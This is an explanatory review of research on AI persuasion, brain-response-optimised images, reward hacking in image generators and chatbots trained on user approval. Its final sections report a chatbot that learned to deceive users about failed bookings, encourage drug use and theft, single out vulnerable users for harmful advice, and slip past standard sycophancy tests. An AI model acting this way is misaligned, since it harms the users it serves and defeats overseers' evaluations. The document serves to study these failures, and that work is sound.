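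AI-written messages have often persuaded without seeming very emotional. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to write about policies such as a smoking ban and gun control. The messages shifted support by about 2 to 4 points out of 100, as much as messages by ordinary people did. Readers nearly always assumed a human had written the AI messages, but they judged their writers to be more logical, less angry and less inclined to tell stories. Human messages were also usually more emotionally vivid in the studies that Hölbling and colleagues reviewed.

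Matching a political message to the reader's moral values can slightly increase how much they are willing to donate. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports an experiment with AI-written political messages that appealed to moral values such as fairness or loyalty. More liberal participants were willing to give more to politicians whose messages suited liberal values, but only about $2 more out of $100 for each standard deviation of liberalism.

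Warmth and pressure have not been reliably effective either. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested warm assistants and ones that tailored their answers, and found that the neutral, untailored version was at least as persuasive as any tailored one. In the policy conversations that Akbulut and colleagues studied, instructions to use tactics such as fear and guilt did not clearly help.

### A reward model for belief change

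Instructions can only make a model use techniques that somebody has thought of. A reward model can pick out whatever works, including combinations that nobody has named. For the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained one to predict changes of opinion:

1. They collected 56,283 persuasive conversations with GPT-4o, with each person's opinion measured before and after.
2. They trained another copy of GPT-4o to predict, from the conversation so far, how far the person's opinion would move.
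3. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn. The reward model scored them all, and the person saw only the one with the highest score.

This method leaves the persuading model unchanged and improves only the choice of replies. If the persuasive effects of the possible replies follow a bell curve, the expected gain from one choice is roughly

gain ≈ r × σ × m

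where σ is how much the replies differ in persuasive effect, r is the correlation between the predicted and true effects, and m depends on the number of replies. For 12 replies m is about 1.63, and for 20 it is about 1.87. Writing many more replies therefore brings only a small improvement, and a perfect reward model would achieve nothing if all the replies were equally persuasive.

That may explain the results. The method added 2.32 points of persuasion for two open Llama models. It raised the smaller one from about 6 points to 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The leading commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average. The researchers think this may be because those models' replies were more alike.

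Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no significant gain in persuasiveness, perhaps because those conversations had succeeded partly for reasons other than the AI's writing, such as an open-minded listener.

The researchers did not report whether the reward model favored emotional replies. It did favor replies with more information, which added an average of 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models' output. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. This estimate is rough, since each claim may count for more when a model makes few of them, but much of the gain could still come from emotional language, flattery, clearer writing or a better choice of arguments.

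Changes that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. The reward model lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information had a much larger effect. With that prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

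The false claims were probably a by-product, because when the researchers told the larger Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce dozens of claims may run out of true ones that help its case. The reward model's training did nothing to discourage false claims, because it rewarded accurate predictions of opinion change, whatever caused the change.

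The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination they tested. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average combination.

### Persuasion outside a paid study

Campaigns have to get people to pay attention, a problem that all these experiments solved in advance. Participants in the expert study earned about £12 an hour for a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than winning an argument. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is much smaller than the low cost of running a chatbot might suggest.

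Short messages would be easier to spread than conversations but may be less persuasive. In the 2025 study, conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages from the same models. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, so the benefit of interaction may depend on the model or the kind of conversation.

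People already talk to chatbots for other reasons, which could give a persuader their attention. Ordinary use does not seem to persuade them, however. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports large shifts when researchers told a model to argue for a side, but no detectable shift when it only discussed the topic. The effect would therefore depend largely on whether someone instructed or trained the chatbot to persuade.

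Telling people that they are dealing with AI may not protect them much. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written policy messages shifted people's opinions by 9.74 points on average. Messages labelled as AI-made were 1.04 points less persuasive than those labelled as human-made, a difference that was not statistically significant. Such labels did reduce enjoyment and empathy for art, perhaps because readers care who wrote a poem about grief but judge a policy argument by its content.

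The contests were also held in text, which favored the AI. The researchers disabled pasting and prevented the human persuaders from writing while they waited for a reply, so the persuaders had to type each message from scratch. Canvassers usually speak to people, often face to face, and many people take advice from friends or doctors they already trust. The canvassers' poor results in text are weak evidence of how they would compare with an AI on a doorstep.

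The participants also risked little. They moved a slider, signed a petition or gave away part of a £1 bonus. They would have more reason to check what the AI told them before making a large donation or voting.

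## Images optimised to raise a predicted response

The reward model for belief change could only choose among replies that a chatbot had already written, but researchers can alter an image step by step to raise the response that a model predicts. Tinbergen did something similar with cardboard gulls. In brain scans, these images have produced stronger responses than neutral photographs, but in the brain areas the researchers targeted, they have not produced stronger responses than the most effective photographs. Developers similarly tune image generators to make pictures that a model predicts people will prefer. This training makes colours more vivid and faces more attractive, but the studies of it have not measured viewers' emotions.

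### How NeuroVolve makes a picture

Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroVolve*, describe a system of that name from Cornell University, which they revised in 2026. It relies on a public collection of brain scans from eight people, who each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes. The scans used functional MRI, which detects the changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. NeuroVolve works as a loop:

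1. An image-recognition program turns a starting photograph, such as one of a cat, into 12,288 numbers that describe its content.
2. An encoding model, trained on one person's scans, uses these numbers to predict how strongly a chosen brain region would respond.
3. An optimiser works out which small change to the numbers would raise the prediction fastest, makes that change, and repeats the process hundreds of times.
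4. An image generator draws a picture from the resulting numbers.
5. A second encoding model, based on a different image-recognition program, predicts the response to the finished picture. The optimiser never uses this model, so it provides a partly independent check.

In its simplest form, the third step follows the rule

z ← z + η∇r(z)

where z is the list of numbers, r(z) the predicted response, ∇r(z) the direction in which the prediction rises fastest, and η the size of the step.

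The optimiser receives no description of what a region responds to. When the team targeted the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, the cat gradually became a human face. Targeting a region that responds to places produced buildings and landscapes, and targeting the first visual area of the cortex produced fine, high-contrast textures. The team could also raise one region's predicted response while lowering another's. Raising the predicted response of the face region and lowering that of the place region produced faces against plain backgrounds.

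For most people and regions, the second encoding model predicted a stronger response to the optimised pictures than to the best photographs. That would meet the first test for a superstimulus if real brains responded as predicted, but the eight people never saw these pictures.

### Pictures made for one person

A superstimulus might work on some people but not others. To look for such differences, Chen and colleagues ran the loop for each of the eight people, starting from the same 1,000 photographs and targeting six visual regions in turn. For each person and region, they kept the 50 pictures with the highest predicted response.

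In all six regions, pictures made for the same person resembled one another more than pictures made for different people. In the face region, people whose most effective photographs were alike also had similar optimised pictures (r = 0.80), but this relationship was weak in three of the other regions. Two people's top photographs for the face region included young children, and their optimised pictures emphasised this further. All of this evidence, including the ranking of the photographs, comes from models. When the team ranked the photographs by measured responses instead, the relationship was significant only in the face region.

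In an earlier study from the same laboratory, *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) did show people pictures personalised for them. They scanned six people, built an encoding model for each, and scanned them again while they looked at new pictures optimised for one face area. That area did not respond detectably more strongly to people's own pictures than to those made for others, but three face areas that handle later stages of processing did. Choosing photographs to suit each person brought no significant gain in any face area.

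### What the amygdala does

The amygdala is a small cluster of cell groups deep in each side of the brain. It receives information from several senses, and researchers think it picks out events that matter to an animal, such as threats and rewards, and prepares the body to react. Its activity can rise for many reasons, so a stronger response doesn't show that someone feels fear, delight or any other particular emotion.

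Jang and Kragel (2025), in *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, used existing scans of 20 people watching the film *500 Days of Summer* to train models to predict amygdala activity from the frames. They gave the models photographs with published emotional ratings, including those in the International Affective Picture System. The predicted response rose slightly with valence but did not track arousal. It also rose with the amount of fine detail in a picture. An optimiser could therefore raise such a model's prediction by adding fine detail, without making the picture more moving.

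The models also predicted real activity only weakly. The correlation between predicted and measured responses averaged about 0.05 for the amygdala, compared with 0.22 for early visual areas. Jang and Kragel then generated pictures for four parts of the amygdala. For three of these parts, the pictures raised the model's response more than pictures made for other targets did. They tested the pictures only on the models, so the study doesn't show how a human amygdala would respond.

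### Testing the pictures on new people

Chen and colleagues used a scanner to test whether pictures affected the amygdala as predicted. From 72,000 photographs, they selected the 65 with the highest predicted amygdala response, the 65 with the lowest and 65 with a predicted response near zero. They then used NeuroVolve to turn each near-zero photograph into two new pictures, one meant to raise amygdala activity and one meant to lower it. The pictures meant to raise activity mostly showed faces with strong expressions, such as broad smiles and open mouths, while those meant to lower it mostly showed buildings and vehicles, with no people.

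Six new people saw all 325 pictures twice. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two sets had the same effect, adjusted for the number of comparisons.

| Comparison of measured amygdala activity | Result | p |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with the highest prediction against neutral photographs | Higher | 0.00000005 |
| Pictures optimised to raise activity against neutral photographs | Higher | 0.000008 |
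| Pictures optimised to raise activity against photographs with the highest prediction | No detectable difference | 0.87 |
| Photographs with the lowest prediction against neutral photographs | Lower | 0.002 |
| Pictures optimised to lower activity against neutral photographs | No detectable difference | 0.088 |

The loop turned neutral photographs into pictures that raised amygdala activity in people whose brain data had not been used to train the models. But these pictures did not raise it more than the best photographs did, so the experiment found no superstimulus for the amygdala.

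It doesn't rule out a stronger effect either. With six viewers, the team could have missed a small difference. To keep the pictures varied, it also stopped each run once the predicted change reached 95% of its maximum, so the pictures were not quite as extreme as possible. The photographs were a demanding comparison, because fewer than one in a thousand were selected. The encoding models averaged predictions from eight other people, and Chen and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a large amount of one viewer's own data might do better.

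The optimised pictures did produce stronger responses than photographs in other parts of the brain, including V4, an area that processes colour and form. This happened whether the pictures were meant to raise or lower amygdala activity, so that aim can't explain the difference. The team suspects that the generated pictures' bright colours and textures caused it. Photographs produced stronger responses in areas that process motion, bodies and social interaction. The paper reports no ratings of how the viewers felt.

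### Other measured responses

Gu and colleagues had already compared optimised pictures with the best photographs for brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and words. They found no significant difference in response in the targeted face and body areas. The photographs produced a stronger response in the targeted word area, probably because the image generator couldn't draw readable text.

Two areas that the team had not targeted, one for faces and one for bodies, responded more strongly to the optimised pictures than to the photographs. The result for the face area also appeared in the second round of scans. This is the closest these studies come to a human superstimulus, but the choice of photographs weakens the comparison. The team had chosen them to excite other areas, and in these two areas they produced no stronger a response than average photographs. Gu and colleagues also suggest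 that the generated faces may have drawn more attention because they were unfamiliar, a problem that also complicated the brain-wave results for neutral AI pictures.

*Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (Shinkle and Lescroart, 2025) also measured responses in a scanner. For four of the five brain areas tested, in each of two people, pictures optimised for an area produced a stronger average response there than pictures optimised for other areas. Not all the differences were statistically significant, and the study did not compare the pictures with the best photographs.

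The evidence from monkeys is stronger because researchers can record directly from brain cells with electrodes, whereas functional MRI gives a slower and less direct signal. *Assessment of human emotional reactions to visual stimuli* (Marczak-Czajka, Redgrave and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Bashivan and colleagues in which optimised pictures activated a macaque's V4 more than figurative pictures did. But V4 responds to shapes and colours, so activating it more doesn't show that the monkey felt more.

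Marczak-Czajka and colleagues did ask people what they felt, using 720 abstract pictures made by the same uphill method. Each picture strongly excited one layer of an image-recognition network. The 150 participants each rated 48 pictures for valence and arousal. Pictures made for some layers scored reliably above or below the neutral midpoint. Simple visual properties such as colour and clutter accounted for 37% of the variation in arousal between layers but did not reliably predict valence. However, the researchers did not optimise the pictures for emotion or show participants photographs for comparison.

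### When an optimiser exploits its predictor

The most dramatic result comes only from a model's predictions. TRIBE v2, which Meta released in 2026, predicts activity across the brain's surface from video, sound and text. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used it to optimise a still image over 3,000 steps to raise the predicted response of the fusiform face area, without an image generator to keep the image natural. The result was a grey pattern with parts resembling eyes, a nose and a jaw.

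TRIBE v2 predicted a response of 0.339 to this pattern, compared with 0.080 to a photograph of a face, 0.039 to a line drawing of a face and −0.020 to random noise. Bladon and Bent call such patterns "adversarial super-stimuli", by which they mean patterns that exploit quirks of the model. They did not show the pattern to any people. They compared it with only one photograph of a face, and other photographs might have scored higher.

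Any method that selects for a high prediction also selects for errors that happen to raise it. Suppose that an image's predicted advantage over the average image, p, is the sum of a true advantage and an independent error, and that both follow bell curves centred on zero. The true advantage to expect is then

expected true advantage = p × V/(V + E)

where V is the variance of the true advantages and E the variance of the errors. If the two are equal, only half the predicted advantage is real. Optimisation can make matters worse than this formula implies, because it moves towards images unlike any in the training data, where errors may be much larger.

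When Bladon and Bent let the optimiser use colour, the predicted response rose only slightly, from 0.339 to 0.343, but a fine pink and teal texture covered the face. They think the texture raised the prediction by exploiting the model, a problem they had chosen the grey version to limit. The pattern with the highest prediction was also not clearly the most face-like.

NeuroVolve has two safeguards against prediction errors. Its generator tends to produce recognisable scenes, and a second encoding model is used to check the finished images. Chen and colleagues still warn that their optimiser may exploit these errors when images are unfamiliar.

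### Tuning image generators on preferences

Many people see pictures from generators tuned on human preferences, though most will never see one made to excite their amygdala. As with text, developers train a reward model on people's choices. For Pick-a-Pic, a widely used dataset of these choices, people saw two generated images with the instruction "Click the image you personally prefer." PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS) are two common reward models for images.

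Some developers use the reward model to retrain the generator. Others leave the generator as it is and adjust the random noise it starts each picture from. One such method, ReNO, adjusts the noise step by step to raise predicted preference, much as NeuroVolve raises predicted brain activity.

The clearest drift is in colour. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro to score higher on HPS. Its pictures became more vivid, and many were over-saturated and unrealistic. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which the score kept rising after picture quality collapsed at around training step 160.

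Colour saturation is one of the more likely features of a superstimulus, but here only the reward model's score kept rising, and the researchers who looked at the pictures thought they had got worse. HPS is also poor at detecting faults. Hong and colleagues gave it 202 pairs of pictures in which one had an obvious defect, such as a duplicated limb, and it scored the one without the defect higher in only 53% of pairs.

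Moderate tuning can still improve a generator. On a standard benchmark, training Janus-Pro on HPS raised its realism score from 0.36 to 0.45 and its aesthetics score from 0.38 to 0.61. The problems grow as training continues. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original generator, but *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that this mostly delays the drift. Once their scores had risen by the same amount, generators trained with and without the penalty had similar problems.

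Tuning can also shift the style and content of images. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes generators that converge on a single style or produce overexposed images. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), a tuned generator sometimes added people who weren't in the prompt and tended towards an anime style when the prompt didn't specify a realistic one.

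### More attractive faces

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, traced one kind of drift to the raters. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although two in each set were real photographs. People tended to rank the real face they found more attractive above the other real one. They did so even when asked to judge only image quality, though the bias was smaller than when they judged by taste.

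Reward models trained on people's choices between images also tend to give higher scores to attractive faces. Mannering and colleagues used software to change 40 facial attributes one at a time, and attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of the five reward models they tested. The correlation was 0.64 for PickScore and 0.68 for a version of HPS.

The researchers then asked generators for "a photo of an unattractive face" and applied ReNO with HPS. For one generator, PixArt-α, average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the optimisation overrode a request the generator had otherwise followed. The ratings came from a model trained on labelled photographs of celebrities, so they don't show that viewers would find the faces more attractive than those of human models. In a separate test, retraining generators on preference scores also made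 faces younger and more feminine.

Other changes depend on the reward model. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that optimising with PickScore raised the share of pictures that a classifier marked as sexual or otherwise unsafe by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. After optimisation with HPS or ImageReward, software classified more than 80% of pictures of Black people as showing White people. ImageReward also turned many women into men, the opposite of the shift that Mannering and colleagues saw. Optimisation therefore amplifies whatever the particular reward model scores highly, rather than moving faces towards one shared ideal.

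### Whether the tuned pictures move people

None of these studies compared viewers' emotional responses to the images before and after tuning. Mannering and colleagues asked people about attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity. The other teams relied mainly on software scores and their own inspection of the pictures.

Tuning may make pictures more pleasant without making them more intense. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that many reward models give high scores to cheerful, polished images and low scores to images of fear or sadness. HPSv3, a later version of HPS, gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while typical polished AI images score between 10 and 15. One painting is weak evidence, and its rough style may have lowered the score as much as its subject did. The way HPSv3's developers chose their data would also favour conventional taste. Annotators had to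 agree with professional artists 80% of the time to qualify, and the developers trained the model only on pairs of images where a very large majority of annotators agreed. An image that some people find overwhelming and others find ugly would probably be excluded.

Guo and colleagues also asked for deliberately unattractive pictures, for instance with poor lighting and no background detail. HPSv3 scored one picture that followed such a request at 0.17, and a conventional picture that ignored it at 11.56. A generator tuned on these scores may therefore give a prettier picture to someone who wants a bleak one or an ordinary face. This can work against the user's aims without stirring any strong emotion.

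## A chatbot trained on simulated users' approval

Unlike a picture, a chatbot learns about the person using it and can influence what they believe and do before they rate it. Training on users' ratings can therefore reward a chatbot for flattering or misleading users as well as for helping them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users. Their chatbot learned to encourage drug use and theft, hide failed bookings, and give harmful advice selectively to the users who rewarded it.

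### How training multiplies a small advantage

As in the tuning of image generators, RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Developers therefore look for the model π that maximises

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

where r(y) is the reward for a reply y, E is the average over the trained model's replies, and π₀ is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities differ, and β is the strength of the penalty for drift. The best possible model is

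π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the first expression as β ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*). Training can't change the first term, and the second is never above zero, so the maximum comes when π equals π*. Comparing two replies removes Z, which leaves a simple rule: training multiplies the odds of one reply against another by exp(reward gap/β).

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's replies are emotionally intense, and each gets 0.5 more reward than a calm reply. With a penalty of β = 0.25, training multiplies the odds of an intense reply by exp(2), or about 7.4, and the share of intense replies rises to about 28%. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(5), or about 148, and the share rises to about 89%.

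The example assumes that intense replies get more approval. If they got 0.5 less, the same training at β = 0.1 would cut their share to about 0.04%. The formula does not inherently favor emotion or manipulation, and it applies equally to training on clicks.

The simple rule also assumes that every intense reply has the same advantage. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that the change in a class of replies' share depends on the average of exp(r/β), not on the average reward. A few high-scoring replies can therefore outweigh many poor ones. Suppose that one intense reply in ten earns 0.5 more than a calm one, and the other nine earn 0.2 less. Intense replies are then worse on average, and with β = 1 their share falls from 5% to 4.5%. With β = 0.1 it rises from 5% to 44%, which a developer who checked only average rewards would not expect.

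Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models favour agreement over accuracy. They used quiz questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The test covered factual mistakes, so it doesn't show how often reward models favour emotional intensity.

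The researchers suspect that this bias is stronger when the person who writes a message also rates the reply, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to prefer a reply that agrees with it. They haven't tested this, but in user feedback the same person always does both. Users also rate a reply before they know how its advice turned out. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues point out in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) that regret or progress towards a goal may take weeks to appear, while training relies on immediate signals.

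### Four settings and what the model learned

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and repeated the following steps:

1. The chatbot held conversations of one or two turns with simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about 128,000 opening situations for them.
2. A language model took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In most settings, this was another copy of Llama-3-8B.
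3. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. They trained the chatbot on these labels and returned to the first step with the updated version, until the ratings stopped rising.

The training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only examples marked good or bad, not comparisons between pairs of replies. KTO also limits drift with a β, which the team set to 0.1. However, the worked example doesn't predict their results, because KTO learns from the labels, not the size of the reward gap.

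| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as drinking or stealing | To encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Bookings | Good news, when the booking tool had failed and they couldn't see the error | To claim success, discourage the booking or carry on as if nothing had happened |
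| Advice on risky actions | Later replies, if they had tried something such as gambling and enjoyed it | To play down the risks, so that more of them went ahead |
| Politics | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model behaved acceptably in almost every case, though some of its advice on risky actions was not acceptable and it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called this borrowing, told her nobody would notice, and said it was proud of her.

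In therapy conversations, the chatbot learned to use warmth and praise, among other things. But in booking conversations, a plain false statement that the tickets were booked also got a good rating, which shows that manipulation can win approval without warmth or praise.

The team found the same pattern in three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't limited to one small model.

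### Why 2% of users were enough

It is implausible that every user in a therapy conversation would reward encouragement to drink, so Williams and colleagues divided these users into two groups. One group rewarded harmful encouragement, and the chatbot's notes described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other preferred sound advice, and the notes described them as independent. Even when the vulnerable group made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while advising everyone else appropriately.

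The formula's multiplier applies separately to each kind of conversation, which helps explain why a sensible majority doesn't protect the minority. Suppose harmful encouragement starts at 5% of replies for everyone, and scores 0.5 higher than other replies with vulnerable users and 0.5 lower with the rest. With β = 0.1, its share rises to 89% for the vulnerable 2% of users and falls to 0.04% for the others. Across all users it falls from 5% to about 1.8%, so judged by the overall average, the chatbot would seem to have improved. If the chatbot couldn't tell the groups apart, the majority's ratings would outweigh the minority's and the behaviour would almost disappear.

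The result therefore depends on whether the chatbot can recognise the users who will reward it. The word "gullible" in the notes was an obvious clue, so the team tried others, with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users. In one test the only clue was the user's favourite colour. The chatbot learned that users who liked red rewarded harmful encouragement, and did so faster than with the original notes. The researchers suggest that calling a user gullible may have made the model more careful at first.

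In another test, vulnerable users and other users began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they continued the conversation. After training, 75% of its conversations with vulnerable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users. It had learned to distinguish the groups, but it also gave harmful responses to many users it misjudged.

The team also asked trained models to write out their reasoning before replying, and the reasoning nearly always presented harmful advice as good for the user. One model wrote that a restaurant owner needed methamphetamine to keep his job. When the notes described the same man as open to other ways of managing stress, the model warned him against a relapse. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so these passages don't prove an intention to manipulate.

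### Remedies that backfired

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training. This reduced the behaviour only slightly, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. The safety examples didn't include vulnerable users asking for encouragement, which may be why the model could learn from them and still learn to behave harmfully with such users. This is consistent with the formula, since a reward in one kind of conversation need not affect behaviour in another.

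The other remedy was to filter the conversations before training. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, vetoed those in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. The team tried basing the vetoes on a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point scale of harm. In another version, the team used the vetoed conversations as thumbs-down examples. The vetoes often helped, but no version worked best in every case.

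In the booking setting, vetoes stopped the chatbot from learning to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. The chatbot was still rewarded for avoiding bad news, so it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they should travel in such weather. A customer would eventually discover a false confirmation, but might never realise that advice about the weather had covered up a software error. The veto model often missed this behaviour, although it had access to the error and the researchers had told it that the user did not.

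Harmful conversations that the filter missed don't explain every failure. In therapy talk and politics, the conversations that passed the filter were mostly harmless, yet the chatbot still learned to produce harmful ones. The researchers think it generalised from borderline cases. If the most approving of the permitted replies are also the closest to being harmful, training on them can lead the next version to produce harmful replies.

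### What the standard tests missed

Williams and colleagues then gave the trained chatbots public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. In one sycophancy test, the chatbot answers quiz questions with and without a hint such as "I think the answer is…", which shows whether the hint changes its answer. In another, it gives feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions, which shows whether its feedback is kinder when the user says they wrote the work. In the toxicity test, it completes unfinished sentences.

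Test scores often stayed about the same, even for chatbots trained entirely on exploitable users. The chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the original model. The tests included no vulnerable person who wanted encouragement, so they seldom triggered the behavior the chatbot had learned. Adding safety data made the scores more misleading, because it improved them without making therapy talk much safer.

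However, the harmful behaviour also appeared outside the situations used in training. The chatbot trained to give advice on risky actions also lied about bookings, which were not part of its training. The tests covered the wrong situations, and checking conversations like those used in training worked better. A judge model could recognise open encouragement in therapy talk but often missed subtle steering, and an outside evaluator wouldn't normally have access to the training conversations.

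### Whether the users were too easy to exploit

The main objection is that the experiment's setup produced its result. In therapy conversations, the researchers' instructions led simulated users to reward harmful encouragement. The booking tool always failed. In the setting with risky actions, a user who took up gambling had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. Williams and colleagues themselves call this setup unrealistic.

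A simulated user is also a model of a person, and training may exploit mistakes in the model. The same problem occurred in the image experiments, when an optimiser found patterns that raised a predicted brain response for the wrong reasons. A language model acting as a gambler might reward a reply that a real gambler would find absurd or frightening.

The researchers reply that they wanted to show what can happen, not how often it does. Because 2% of users were enough, the result requires only that some people behave like the simulated users. Some might, because people like validation, rate advice before its consequences appear, and can't see everything a chatbot does on their behalf. Testing the harmful chatbots on real people would also have raised ethical problems.

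This answers the objection that most users are sensible, but leaves open how strong the effect would be, because real feedback is sparse and noisy and companies combine it with other rewards. A minority can shape a chatbot's behaviour only if its members give enough feedback and share something the chatbot can recognise. The booking result depends least on unusual users, since almost anyone would thank an assistant for a confirmation that looked genuine.

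### Hearts and thumbs from real users

Meta has published the closest test with real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), its researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart. Users gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand. The researchers then trained three versions of Llama-3-70B with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts, and tested each on randomly assigned users with at least a million prompts.

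| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but its replies did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the version with the highest weight began to say goodbye when users were not ending the conversation. Training had exaggerated a surface feature that accompanied approval, as with the over-saturated colours of tuned image generators.

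The 28% increase is well supported, but the 9.7% increase is less certain. As in the Barcelona soundtrack study, the researchers treated repeated responses from the same person as independent. If correcting for this raised the variance by more than about 17%, the smaller increase would no longer be statistically significant. The larger one would remain significant even if the variance rose ninefold.

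The experiment shows that training on real users' approval can change a chatbot's emotional tone, but it didn't measure manipulation or test whether the chatbot treated some users differently. Safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts. The reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, since users seldom give hearts to a chatbot that turns them down. It was also poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones. OpenAI had a similar problem with flattery in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

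Ratings of Anthropic's Claude show more directly whether users approve of risky conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It used software to find conversations that could distort the user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. These conversations received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, except when users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its judgements and, often, said they regretted it. Users who had apparently come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings.

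Nobody showed these users a more careful reply, and they might have liked one just as much. The ratings also cover whole conversations, so it isn't clear which part people liked. Still, the ratings support the assumption the simulation relies on, that some real users reward replies that may harm them.

A company's reward model doesn't necessarily reproduce that preference. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 situations designed to lead Claude to take over a user's judgement, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. When they chose among the replies using a standard Anthropic reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, risky replies became neither much more nor much less common. So it matters whose approval is used, though this reward model offered little protection.

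People may also approve of an adviser that works against them. According to *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), Sabour and colleagues gave people GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective. The odds that a person chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet people rated the advisers as helpful. Those advisers followed instructions and had not learned the behaviour from ratings. But if people approve of bad advice, training on approval can't be relied on to remove it.

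### Newer models and simulated listeners

Later experiments extended the work to other models, mostly with simulated people. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, simulated a mixture of ordinary and biased users and trained an assistant on 20,000 of the resulting conversations. The assistant became less honest even when only 10% of the users were biased. Developers also have reason to use simulated people, who are cheaper and faster than real ones. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a system that learns from simulated engagement. Its developers say they aim for long-term satisfaction, but acknowledge that others could use such rewards to encourage addictive behaviour.

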